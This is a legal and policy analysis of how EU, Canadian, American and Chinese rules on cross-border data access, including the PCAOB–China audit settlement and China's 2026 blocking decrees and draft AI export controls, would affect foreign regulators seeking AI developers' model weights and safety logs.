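The EU has separate rules for personal and non-personal data. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, EU courts and authorities may recognise or enforce a foreign order to hand over personal data only if the order is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. This applies whether the company receiving the order decides how the data is used or handles it on another's behalf.

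Article 48 of the GDPR is a non-recognition rule, which means that a foreign order is not in itself a ground for sending data abroad. A company may still comply with the order if it has another ground under the GDPR, such as an important public interest that EU or national law recognises. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, expects the company to have both a lawful reason for using the data and a separate ground for sending it abroad. A company that lacks either one risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide annual sales, so the GDPR can have the effect of a ban.

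The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers non-personal data held by cloud companies. Its Article 32 works as follows:

1. A provider of data processing services, which usually means a cloud company, must take technical, organisational and legal measures against foreign government access to non-personal data held in the EU. The duty applies where access would conflict with EU law or the law of a member state.
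2. If a foreign court or agency orders the provider to hand over such data, the order has legal effect in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement with the EU or a member state.
3. Where no agreement exists and obeying would risk such a conflict, the provider may hand over the data only if the foreign legal system meets three conditions. It must require the order to be specific and to set out its reasons and proportionality. A court there must be able to review the provider's objection. That court must also have the power to consider the interests that EU or national law protects.
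4. The provider may ask the national authority for international legal cooperation whether the order meets these conditions, especially if trade secrets are at stake. That authority may consult the Commission. If the provider thinks the order could affect national security or defence, it must ask. It may refuse the order if the authority finds that the conditions are not met or fails to answer within a month.
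5. A provider that complies must hand over as little as it can. It must tell the customer first, unless the request serves law enforcement and telling the customer would undermine it.

Article 32 applies only when another rule already protects the data, and the Act's preamble gives trade secrets, intellectual property and national security as examples. An American search warrant might well satisfy its conditions, because a judge must approve the warrant, it must describe what investigators want, and the provider can object in court. China's Data Security Law of 2021 is stricter, because it requires official approval before anyone gives data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement.

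The wording is also unclear about cases where a treaty exists but the foreign authority ignores it. The conditions apply "in the absence of an international agreement", so the provider might have to refuse outright until the authority uses the treaty. On a more lenient reading, the conditions would apply whenever no treaty covers the particular order. The difference matters less for AI regulators, because mutual legal assistance treaties deal mainly with crime, and a routine demand for evaluation results would usually have no treaty behind it.

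European governments also demand data regardless of where it is stored. Osler's *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* notes that Britain can order companies to produce data stored overseas. It adds that the EU's e-Evidence Regulation lets a court in one member state order a cloud provider in another to produce evidence, wherever the evidence is stored. These powers make it hard for European governments to argue that control of data never justifies demanding it.

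### Model weights and evaluation logs on a European cloud

No court or regulator appears to have applied Article 32 of the Data Act to model weights or safety data, so what follows is inference from the text. The Act defines data as any digital representation of "acts, facts or information", which seems broad enough to cover a file of weights. A government seeking the weights could argue that they are closer to software, since the Act uses a separate term, digital assets, for things such as applications. Evaluation logs fit the definition more clearly because they record what happened in a test.

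Either kind of file would also need protection under another law. A developer that keeps its weights and test results confidential could probably claim them as trade secrets. Published weights would not qualify, but the developer's unpublished logs still could.

Some of this material may also be personal data, such as logs that contain testers' names or users' conversations, and Article 48 of the GDPR would apply to those parts. It may apply to weights too. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because people may be able to extract some of that data from it. A developer could use that opinion to resist a foreign order for its weights, but it would then have to accept that the GDPR also governs the model in its ordinary business.

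Article 32 binds the cloud provider but not its customer. If a developer rents servers in Frankfurt, the cloud provider may have to refuse a foreign agency's order for the weights, but the developer can still download them and send them to the agency without breaching Article 32. The agency would therefore do better to order the developer directly, and only another law, such as the GDPR or the French blocking statute, could stop the disclosure.

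Some developers may count as cloud providers themselves, because they sell access to their models over the internet. The Act applies this chapter to non-personal data that such providers hold in the EU, without limiting it to their customers' data. Read literally, that would require a developer to protect its own weights on European servers. But the duty to warn "the customer" suggests that legislators had customers' data in mind, and a court could easily read the article that way.

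The choice of cloud company can also affect whether foreign authorities can obtain data. Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026) concludes from Microsoft's June 2025 testimony to the French Senate that American providers cannot guarantee to keep data beyond the reach of American legal process, wherever they store it. Two lawyers make the same point about storage in Europe in LeMagIT's *Données hébergées en Europe*. They describe SecNumCloud, a French security certification that requires cloud providers to be legally independent to limit their exposure to foreign law.

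A developer could also encrypt its weights and keep the key, so that the cloud company had nothing readable to hand over. This works well for stored copies but is harder for a model in use, because the computer has to decrypt the weights to run it. The developer then depends on special hardware to prevent the cloud company from reading them.

### Canada's order to OVHcloud

Canadian authorities have criminally charged OVHcloud, a large French cloud company, for withholding data that French officials told it not to hand over directly. The dispute began on 19 April 2024, when the Ontario Court of Justice ordered OVH's French parent company and its Canadian subsidiary to give the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) customer information linked to four internet addresses. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. The police wanted to know who was behind the accounts and when they had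 connected, but did not ask for message contents.

SISSE, the French office that advises companies on the 1968 blocking law, objected in letters of May 2024 and January 2025. According to heise online's *Canadian Court*, it warned that giving the data directly to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) would be illegal. In February 2025 the French justice ministry promised to speed up a formal request if Canada made one, and OVH had already preserved the data. The RCMP still insisted on direct disclosure. On 25 September 2025, Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order and gave OVH until 27 October to comply.

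privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a critical account by a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands, sets out the reasoning. The judge found that the Canadian subsidiary had enough control over the data, partly because it had helped police with a foreign internet address before. The parent company had no office in Canada, but the judge held that it had a "virtual presence" there, since OVH ran Canadian data centres and its website presented the group as a single global business.

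In *R v. Love*, an Alberta appeals court accepted that police could obtain data from a foreign company with a virtual presence in Canada. The Supreme Court of Canada declined in April 2023 to hear an appeal. Mostowfi (2023) describes the ruling as the current guidance but finds its practical effect much less clear.

The judge accepted that the French blocking law applied, but she saw no real risk of prosecution because France had rarely enforced it. She also held that police could choose between a court order and the treaty. In her view, Canada's interest in a national security investigation outweighed comity.

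The lawyer disputes almost every step. Craigslist, the website in the 2018 case that introduced virtual presence, had promised to obey a Canadian order if it received one, whereas OVH's parent company denied that the court had jurisdiction. The lawyer also argues that a subsidiary does not control its parent just because the parent has chosen to help it in the past. If courts treat voluntary help as proof of control, companies will have good reason to stop helping.

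The argument for using the treaty is especially hard to answer because France had offered to act quickly, and OVH says that French authorities expected to process a request within weeks. China, by contrast, had a poor record on treaty requests, which counted against the three Chinese banks in 2019. The Canadian ruling made the treaty optional even when it was likely to work. The RCMP might have doubted France's promise, or preferred not to share details of a security investigation with another government, but neither concern seems to have been the judge's main reason.

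The case also shows the limits of the French reform of 2022. OVH's two letters from SISSE persuaded the judge that French law prohibited the disclosure, but not that France would punish it. The reform has worked better in private lawsuits such as *Pitt v Jolie*.

The French government declined to discuss the case when a member of parliament asked about it. In its answer of 3 March 2026, published in the Assemblée nationale's *Décision d'un tribunal canadien concernant OVHcloud*, it said that the 1968 law applies to foreign requests for data on servers in France and that the maximum fine for a company is 90,000 euros. On this view, an AI developer that stores its safety data in France could invoke the law against a foreign agency's direct demand, though a Canadian judge might again disregard it because the risk of punishment is small.

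OVH asked the Ontario Superior Court in late October 2025 to review the order and suspend it during the review. No ruling on that request appears to be public. On 31 July 2026 OVHcloud (2026) announced that Canadian authorities had charged the French parent and the Canadian subsidiary with failing to comply with the order and obstructing justice. The companies intend to fight the charges, and a trial could test whether French law excuses their refusal.

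A conviction would worry foreign AI developers that sell to Canadians over the internet. Canadian police can use the same kind of order for business records other than customer data. If they suspected a crime, they could probably demand incident logs from a developer with no office in Canada. An order for weights would be harder to justify, because police would have to explain why a copy of the whole model was evidence of the offence.

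Canada may also have to consider how such orders affect its trade with Europe. *What If the U.S. Demanded This?* (Geist, 2026) examines the cloud conditions in Canada's digital package with the EU by imagining that Washington had proposed them. The conditions appear to rule out any Canadian police or security agency powers over cloud providers that conflict with European rules on government access. This could put more pressure on Ottawa than the French blocking law has, because Canadian cloud companies would lose access to European government contracts if Canada did not meet the conditions.

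Canada's parliament is considering Bill C-22, which Geist says would let courts authorise police to request subscriber and connection data directly from foreign platforms. The House of Commons has passed the bill, and the Senate proposed amendments in late November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026). The bill gives some support to OVH's argument that existing law does not clearly reach companies abroad, although the government may only want to codify a power that courts already recognise.

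## China's refusal to release audit papers and how it was settled, 2002 to 2022

The United States and China took almost twenty years to settle their dispute over the working papers of Chinese accounting firms. France and Canada have not settled their comparable dispute over OVH's customer data. The audit dispute is the closest completed precedent for a regulator that wants an AI developer's safety data, because the American regulator needed confidential technical records for routine supervision, even when it suspected no crime, and China would not release them.

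### What the American regulator had to inspect

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. A firm must register with the PCAOB to audit such a company, even if it is in Shanghai. Each year the PCAOB inspects the firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, interview the staff and read the working papers, which record what the auditors tested and what evidence supported their opinion.

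The PCAOB supervises auditors rather than their clients, but an auditor's papers reveal a lot about the client, including its contracts, customers and bank accounts. When the client was a state oil company or a large internet platform, the Chinese government could treat some of this information as a state secret. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued rules that limited American access to audit papers on national security grounds. The rules required auditors to keep papers produced in China inside the country unless the authorities approved a transfer.

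Article 177 of China's Securities Law, in force since March 2020, put similar restrictions into a statute. It bars foreign securities regulators from investigating or collecting evidence directly in China. It also bars any organisation or person from sending documents about securities business abroad without the consent of the CSRC and other relevant departments. Because the second rule allows transfers with consent, the Chinese government could release any paper it chose to.

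Chinese authorities rarely chose to release audit papers. They insisted on reviewing the papers before the PCAOB saw them, and on a cooperation agreement first. Flook (2021), in *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*, quotes the PCAOB as saying that other countries had similar legal requirements and that it had reached agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities. The secrecy laws alone therefore do not explain China's refusal. The PCAOB signed a memorandum with China in 2013 and began a trial inspection in 2016, which ended in an impasse over access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022).

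### The audit firms caught between two governments

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American stock markets and the PCAOB, first put pressure on the audit firms. In 2012 it brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG, PwC and BDO for refusing to hand over papers about Chinese clients it was investigating for possible fraud. The firms raised the foreign compulsion defence, citing Chinese law.

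An administrative judge at the SEC rejected the defence in January 2014 and barred the four largest firms from auditing American-listed companies for six months. The judge reasoned that the firms had registered with the PCAOB and taken on this business knowing they might be unable to meet its conditions. They appealed, and the suspension never took effect. In February 2015 each of the four paid $500,000 and agreed to provide papers in future through the CSRC, which had by then begun to pass some on.

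The suspension would have left many Chinese companies without an auditor and disrupted the audits of American companies with large Chinese operations, so the SEC also had reasons to settle. The settlement gave it a way to request papers for particular investigations, but the PCAOB still could not carry out regular inspections. Punishing the firms could have only a limited effect because the Chinese government controlled the papers.

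### The threat to remove Chinese companies from American markets

In April 2020 the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee, then listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented a large share of its sales. The Senate passed a bill on foreign audits the next month, and it became law that December as the *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2020). The Act works in four steps:

1. The PCAOB decides whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from inspecting audit firms there completely.
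2. If so, the SEC identifies the listed companies that use those firms. They must disclose any government ownership and name the Chinese Communist Party officials on their boards.
3. After three consecutive years, the SEC must ban trading in the company's shares, both on exchanges and over the counter.
4. The SEC lifts the ban if the company hires an auditor that the PCAOB has inspected. If the company later has another year without inspection, the ban returns for at least five years.

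The penalty falls on the auditor's clients, which had no power to release the papers but mattered much more to the Chinese government than the accounting firms did. The Act also requires the SEC to ban trading, so Chinese negotiators could not hope to persuade the agency to make an exception. This made the threat more believable than the SEC's case against the audit firms had been.

On 16 December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that it could not completely inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. Counting 2021 as the first year, trading bans would begin in 2024, and the Senate had already passed a bill to start them a year earlier. The Congressional Research Service estimated that about 200 Chinese companies, together worth $1.3 trillion, traded in the United States.

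China began to make concessions several months before the two governments signed an agreement. In April 2022 the CSRC proposed dropping a 2009 rule that inspections in China should be conducted mainly by Chinese regulators. The same month it began helping with document requests in three investigations that the PCAOB had opened in March.

### An agreement with two descriptions

The PCAOB, the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed the agreement on 26 August 2022. They have not published the text, reportedly because China asked them not to, and the two governments described it differently. The CSRC said both sides would "communicate and coordinate in advance" on inspections (CFO Brew, *The US and China say they’ve reached agreement on audits*, 2022), while the PCAOB said it would select audits without consulting anyone in China.

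The table compares the Congressional Research Service's summaries of the two descriptions with the results that the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) reported that December.

| Issue | American description | Chinese description | First inspections, according to the PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of audits | The PCAOB chooses alone | Both sides discuss the plans thoroughly | It chose alone, and included types of client that China had earlier refused to open |
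| Sensitive data | Inspectors see everything, some of it on a "view only" basis | Both sides must agree how to use and protect it | China withheld and redacted nothing |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff directly | Chinese officials take part | China arranged every interview and witness requested |
| Copies | The PCAOB may transfer what it needs | Chinese authorities obtain and transfer the papers under Chinese law | China delivered two large batches on time |

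The descriptions can be reconciled. Chinese officials could collect the papers, approve their transfer and sit in on interviews, which respected Article 177, and the PCAOB still received everything it requested. Leaving the text unpublished probably helped, because each government could tell its public that it had given up nothing important.

According to Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms* (2022), "view only" review covered just a limited set of restricted data, such as information that identifies individuals. The PCAOB had accepted this procedure in some other countries. It could still keep restricted data that supported its findings and pass it to the SEC for use in enforcement cases. China therefore gained some control over how inspectors handled the data, but no right to withhold it.

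### The first inspections in Hong Kong

More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong. They began with five audits and added three after learning more about the firms' work. They read thousands of pages on site and took testimony from witnesses whose names they had given the CSRC four days before the agreement.

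Holding the inspections in Hong Kong suited both sides. American officials could work as they did elsewhere without collecting evidence on the mainland, which Article 177 forbids. It was still a concession by China, which had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection, according to the South China Morning Post.

On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its 2021 finding, which ended the immediate risk of trading bans. Two weeks later, after China had complied, Congress strengthened the threat by shortening the period before a ban from three years to two.

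Nicodemus reported in the trade publication Compliance Week that the inspectors found deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, meaning the PCAOB thought the firm had too little evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, called the rates unacceptable, although the PCAOB had said earlier that first inspections in other countries produced similar rates.

Nobody outside the two governments can check whether China withheld anything, and the PCAOB had reason to present its new access as complete. But the results support its account, because the papers showed serious faults in almost every audit, which would be unlikely if someone had cleaned up the papers beforehand.

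Two weeks before the agreement, five of the most sensitive companies, all large and state-owned, announced that they would delist from New York. They included PetroChina, Sinopec and China Life. The companies cited costs and low trading volumes, but the timing suggests that the Chinese government may have preferred losing those listings to opening future audits to inspection. The PCAOB says the audits it chose to inspect still included those of sensitive clients such as large state-owned enterprises.

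### The arrangement since 2022

In 2023 the PCAOB returned for a larger round of inspections covering about a dozen companies, including NetEase, Tencent Music and Didi, according to the Taipei Times (2023). Didi was a hard test because China's internet regulator had heavily fined the ride-hailing company a year earlier over its data handling. That November the PCAOB announced its first major penalties against Chinese audit firms. In the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2023), Williams said leverage from the 2020 Act had made the penalties possible. The PCAOB later revoked a Hong Kong firm's registration, partly over its work for Luckin Coffee, Bloomberg Tax reported.

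American officials became more suspicious in 2026. In February the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told a Senate committee that Chinese auditors would be a main concern for the PCAOB's new members (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026). The new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, according to *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026).

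The arrangement still appears to hold. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China and watched PCAOB staff inspect audits in Shanghai. China's public terms of 2022 had seemed to rule out inspections there. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes this as the first visit to the mainland by a head of the PCAOB, and reports that cooperation still depends on continued full access. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the trip as an effort to sustain the agreement. The PCAOB must consider at least once a year whether to make a new finding against China, and does not appear to have made one since 2022.

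### Why China agreed

The threat to market access was probably the main reason for the settlement. China had refused regular inspections through a decade of talks, a trial inspection and a case against its largest audit firms, but it allowed them within two years of the Act. The Congressional Research Service also thinks the Act likely prompted the agreement. China had other reasons to compromise, since its companies wanted American capital and its economy was weak in 2022, but those do not explain why its concessions followed the American timetable so closely.

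The threat would have been less useful without terms China could accept. Those terms let China present the inspections as cooperation between regulators, with its own officials handling the transfers. But the PCAOB insisted on choosing which audits to inspect. If Chinese officials had chosen them, the inspectors could have read every page and still learned nothing about the clients that worried them. A foreign AI regulator should probably be equally firm about choosing which incidents and test results to examine, and more flexible about where it reads them.

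### How far the precedent applies to AI

The arrangement would work well for documents. A regulator could select incidents from a developer's full list, read the unredacted logs at an agreed office, question the engineers and keep only the extracts that supported its findings. Instructions for getting past a model's safeguards could be treated as restricted data, which inspectors view without copying. But the developer's government might want a stricter rule than China accepted, because the PCAOB could keep restricted data when it needed to, and such instructions are dangerous whoever holds them.

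Testing an AI model is harder to arrange than inspecting audit papers. Audit papers record tests an auditor has already done, so an inspector only has to read them. An evaluator who wants new evidence about a model may have to run it thousands of times, give it tools, turn off its safeguards and look at its internal workings. That takes a lot of computing power and help from the developer's engineers, who could then see what the evaluator was looking for.

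There is also no obvious place to inspect model weights in the way that Hong Kong served for audit papers. China could send boxes of paper there and lose little if an inspector remembered a page. Moving weights to a third country would create another copy that the developer's government could not recall. Inspecting the weights where they are held, or over a remote connection, would avoid creating that copy, but an export control like the American directive of June 2026 could still deny the evaluators access.

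Audit papers also stay useful for a long time. An inspector who reads the papers for the 2021 accounts in late 2022 can still find a weakness that the audit firm will repeat the next year. AI developers replace their models within months, so a regulator that had to wait three years for its threat to take effect would be asking about systems no longer in use.

An AI regulator might also struggle to make the threat of a ban believable. American investors would have lost money if Chinese companies had left New York, but many of those companies were also listed in Hong Kong, where large investors could keep trading the shares. Businesses that lost access to a leading AI model might find nothing as good to replace it, and they would press their government to give in. The regulator could more easily resist that pressure if its law made the ban automatic, as the American Act did. Even so, a developer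 could copy the Chinese state companies by keeping its most sensitive model out of that market and opening only the others to inspection.

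## China's rules against foreign jurisdiction and their reach over AI, 2021 to 2026

Article 177 kept audit papers in China, but it covers only the securities business. Since 2021 the Chinese government has added rules that can block foreign demands for almost any kind of record, and in 2026 it began to use them against foreign governments. In October 2026 it also proposed export controls on the weights of the largest Chinese models. China does not seem to have a rule aimed at foreign AI regulators, but it could use the general rules to stop a Chinese developer from answering their demands.

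### The Commerce Ministry's blocking rules

The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) issued its blocking rules in January 2021. Unlike the European regulation of 1996, they have no annex of foreign laws, so the ministry decides which measures to block as cases arise. The procedure has four steps:

1. A Chinese company must report to the ministry within 30 days if a foreign law stops it from doing normal business with a third country.
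2. Officials from several departments assess whether the foreign measure breaks international law and how it affects China's sovereignty, security and companies.
3. If they find the measure unjustified, the ministry can issue a blocking order, which forbids people and companies in China to recognise, enforce or comply with it.
4. A Chinese company that needs to comply anyway can apply for an exemption, and the ministry normally has 30 days to decide.

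The ministry can warn or fine anyone who ignores an order, although the rules set no amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026).

The ministry issued no order for more than five years. Its first order, on 2 May 2026, covered American sanctions on five refineries that the US Treasury accused of dealing in Iranian oil. The sanctions freeze the refineries' assets and prohibit transactions with them. According to the law firm Reed Smith, Chinese citizens and organisations must not recognise the sanctions, enforce them in China or comply with the two American executive orders behind them. A bank in Shanghai that kept a refinery's account open could lose its access to dollars, but closing the account would now break Chinese law.

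Little public evidence shows what banks and traders did next, and the order may have been tested only briefly. Morrison Foerster cites media reports that President Trump was considering lifting the sanctions on the refineries after his visit to China that May. By late June the United States had temporarily lifted sanctions on Iranian oil, according to a Shenzhen government bulletin, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). Both steps could have resulted from wider talks with China and Iran, so they are weak evidence that the order worked.

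In February and March 2026 Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company, sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks for about $40 million. Haiyue, which was not itself under sanctions, had wired the money through the banks to a Hong Kong company in 2023, and the banks had frozen it or released it to the US Treasury. Haiyue relied partly on the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, which lets Chinese companies recover losses from anyone who harms them by carrying out discriminatory foreign measures. Courts in Beijing and Shanghai agreed to hear the cases.

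The 2021 rules would be poorly suited to use against a foreign AI regulator. They deal mainly with foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries, and an EU request for test results does not restrict that trade.

### Article 36 of the Data Security Law

A regulator's request for records is much closer to what Article 36 of the Data Security Law covers. Since September 2021, the article has barred organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. The law defines data as any record of information, in electronic or other form, which plainly includes incident logs and almost certainly includes model weights.

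The ban applies automatically, without any finding that the foreign demand is improper, so it covers even modest requests. A company that breaches it risks a fine of up to 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) and can lose its business licence if the consequences are serious.

A developer might argue that Article 36 does not apply to the AI Office because the office is neither a court nor a police force. The argument would probably fail, because Chinese officials also use *zhifa*, the word for law enforcement, to describe the work of administrative regulators. The article also sets no deadline for the approving authority, so a long delay could have the same effect as a refusal.

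Article 36 does not cover data stored outside China. A Chinese developer that keeps its European incident logs in Singapore could hand them over without breaching the article.

### How Decree 835 works

In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Decree 835, which gives the government a broader power to block a particular foreign investigation and punish foreigners who take part. The ban need not be limited to data stored in China. Law firms date the decree to either 7 or 13 April, apparently because the government published it several days after adopting it. The decree can apply to antitrust, anti-corruption and data protection measures as well as sanctions, according to Debevoise's *China’s New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026).

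The Justice Ministry leads the process and decides whether a foreign measure is an improper use of jurisdiction. It considers international law, the foreign state's connection with the conduct, the harm to China or its citizens and companies, and any "other factors" it thinks relevant. A foreign regulator that supervises AI models sold in its own market could point to an obvious connection, but the ministry still makes the decision. The ministry can inspect premises and collect documents while it investigates, and can try to settle the matter with the foreign government.

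Once the ministry has identified an improper measure, nobody may carry it out or help others do so. The decree lets the ministry announce its finding but does not require it to. A Chinese company with special reasons to comply with the measure can apply to the ministry for an exemption. It must state the facts, its reasons and how much it needs to disclose. Debevoise read the ban as covering foreigners too, while only Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for an exemption. Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies count as Chinese for this purpose. No public example shows how the ministry decides, according to CMS's *State Council Decree 835*.

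If a company obeys the foreign measure anyway, officials can summon it for a talk and order it to correct its conduct. The ministry can also issue a prohibition order, which bars a named company or person from carrying out the measure or assisting with it. Because the names are similar, the table compares the 2021 blocking order with the two main steps under Decree 835.

| Measure | Who issues it | Who must obey | What disobedience can lead to | Known uses |
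|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking order under the 2021 rules | Commerce Ministry | People and companies in China | Warnings, orders to correct, fines | American sanctions on five refineries |
| Finding that a foreign measure is improper | Justice Ministry | Any organisation or individual | A talk with officials, a prohibition order, civil claims | EU investigations of Nuctech and JD.com |
| Prohibition order | Justice Ministry | The company or person it names | Fines and limits on public contracts, trade, data transfers and travel | None by late August 2026 |

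The heavier penalties apply to violating prohibition orders or the government's countermeasures. A Chinese company that ignored only the general finding would therefore seem to face a lawsuit or a summons before a fine. This lets the ministry warn a company first, but it also makes the immediate risk harder to prove to a foreign judge.

The government can add foreigners who promote or take part in an improper measure to a Malicious Entity List. It can then freeze their assets in China, refuse them visas, fine them, and forbid anyone in China to trade with them or send them data. It can extend these measures to organisations that a listed person controls or helps to run. Debevoise think the word "promote" could cover people who lobby for a foreign measure. An outside laboratory that tested Chinese models for a European regulator would face at least as much risk. A listed person can apply for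 relief after changing their conduct. By late August 2026 the government had not publicly listed anyone.

The decree also lets Chinese citizens and companies sue anyone who harms them by carrying out an improper measure, and ask a Chinese court to stop the conduct and award compensation. A case under the older Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law suggests how far such claims might go. In May 2026, the Chinese semiconductor company Wingtech sued its Dutch subsidiary, Nexperia, and senior executives for about $1.2 billion over losses it blames on measures by the Dutch authorities. If Wingtech wins, the European subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer would have to consider whether its parent could sue it for obeying a European order.

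### Two European investigations

The Justice Ministry has used Decree 835 twice, both times to keep information held in China from the European Commission. Both cases arose from investigations under the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets the Commission act against companies whose government support distorts competition in Europe.

The first concerned Nuctech, a state-owned maker of security scanners. The Commerce Ministry had concluded in January 2025 that the EU's subsidy investigations were a barrier to trade. The Commission then demanded extensive information from Chinese banks, according to Morrison Foerster. On 15 May 2026 the Justice Ministry declared the Commission's cross-border practices improper. It accused the Commission of "wantonly demanding" unnecessary information located in China, as translated in *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech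 as “Unjustified”* (Laprévote, Kaniecki and colleagues, 2026). The ministry's spokesperson also called the regulation a protectionist tool that the EU had invented for itself, according to 中評社's *司法部談歐盟外國補貼調查構成不當域外管轄* (2026).

On 19 August the ministry made the same finding about the investigation of JD.com, a Chinese online retailer that wanted to buy the German electronics chain Ceconomy. The notice, which 扬子晚报's *司法部发布公告 认定欧盟相关做法构成不当域外管辖* (2026) reproduces, contains only a few sentences and does not list the requests the ministry objects to. JD.com, its suppliers and its banks would have to work out for themselves which answers were still legal.

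According to CMS, the ministry objected to how the Commission was collecting information, but did not deny its right to review the JD.com deal or try to end the investigation. The objection is narrow because the Commission can continue with what it finds in Europe. But the ministry acted while the Commission was still gathering evidence, before any reported penalty against Nuctech. An AI developer could therefore face a Chinese ban as soon as a foreign regulator requests information.

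The legal basis for applying the decree to requests for stored data is slightly unclear. Debevoise reads Article 19 of the decree to mean that more specific Chinese laws take priority in their own fields, while CMS thinks those laws can apply alongside it. If Debevoise is right, such requests might fall under Article 36 of the Data Security Law instead, but the Nuctech and JD.com cases suggest that the Justice Ministry sees no obstacle to using the decree for them.

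### Limits on supply-chain inquiries

Decree 834, which the State Council issued just before Decree 835, covers the security of China's supply chains. Article 13 prohibits anyone from collecting information about them in ways that break Chinese law. It mostly repeats existing bans in laws on espionage, data security and statistics, and it does not define collecting information. Debevoise thinks it is unlikely to cover ordinary checks before a business deal, but expects it to cover unapproved audits that check for forced labour under American import rules. In 2023 China raided the Mintz Group, an American consultancy, and later fined it about $1.5 million under the statistics law, reportedly over such work.

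The decree also lets the government investigate foreign companies that cut off Chinese suppliers or customers contrary to normal market practice. The government can ban these companies from trading with China, and it can restrict people in China who violate its countermeasures from leaving the country.

This decree would matter to an AI regulator mainly when the regulator investigated a developer's suppliers. An inquiry into how a model was secured might require the names of the companies that supplied its chips, data and computing clusters. An auditor who interviewed those suppliers in China could breach Article 13, although there is no sign that the government has applied the article to AI. The developer's own test results do not look like supply-chain information, so the decree would do little to protect them.

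### The draft export controls on AI

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposal would ban the export of 6 of the 23 that concern AI and require a licence for the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

The planned bans cover tools that write and disguise malicious code to attack critical systems, and advanced agents meant mainly for defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure. China would also ban the export of models that are offered as services and trained on its "core data", the most sensitive class under the Data Security Law. Models trained on "important data", one class lower, would normally need a licence. A developer would be exempt if such data made up no more than 0.1% of the total and several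 safety conditions were met, or if the data was lawfully public. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that these rules could apply even when a company sends only the weights abroad and leaves the training data in China.

For other large models, the proposal would require a licence if any one of three tests is met:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of the total computation spent on training.
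- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- The model ranks in the world's top ten on certain public evaluations at the time of export.

The licence would cover the weights, important checkpoints saved during training, source code, architecture and techniques for training or running the model efficiently. According to ChinaTalk (2026), no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that computation. Four Chinese models had passed two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

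The ranking test is harder to predict. The ranking can be based on performance, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, and the proposal does not name the organisation whose ranking decides. A fairly small model could need a licence because it came ninth on one list. A model that was free to export might also become restricted a month later, since the test depends on what competitors have released.

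Whether a developer needs an export licence would depend on how it offers a model abroad, as well as on the model's size. According to the Commerce Ministry's explanation, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), a developer would not need a licence to let foreign customers use a restricted model through an interface, app or website, but would need one to install the model on servers abroad. If the developer owned those servers and the risks seemed manageable, it could receive the licence automatically.

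Technology that developers have already published would be exempt, but National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) points out that the exemption does not cover a model's first release. To publish restricted weights, a developer would need a licence, which the ministry proposes to grant automatically. The ministry has not yet explained who would qualify, so developers cannot know whether automatic approval is a formality or a chance for officials to stop a release.

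Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot have already reduced the hacking abilities of new models and that Alibaba released its latest flagship without the weights. The draft rule may have contributed, but Alibaba also has commercial reasons to keep the weights of its best model private. ChinaTalk sees an incentive for companies to publish weights sooner, because those published before the rule becomes final would stay exempt.

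With immediate effect from 16 October, the ministry has required exporters of the listed technologies to register before they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad, or let a foreigner take control of it. The ministry can add other cases. Exporters do not need approval to register, but the government learns from the filing who wants the technology and why. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk says may refer to open releases and code shared within a corporate group.

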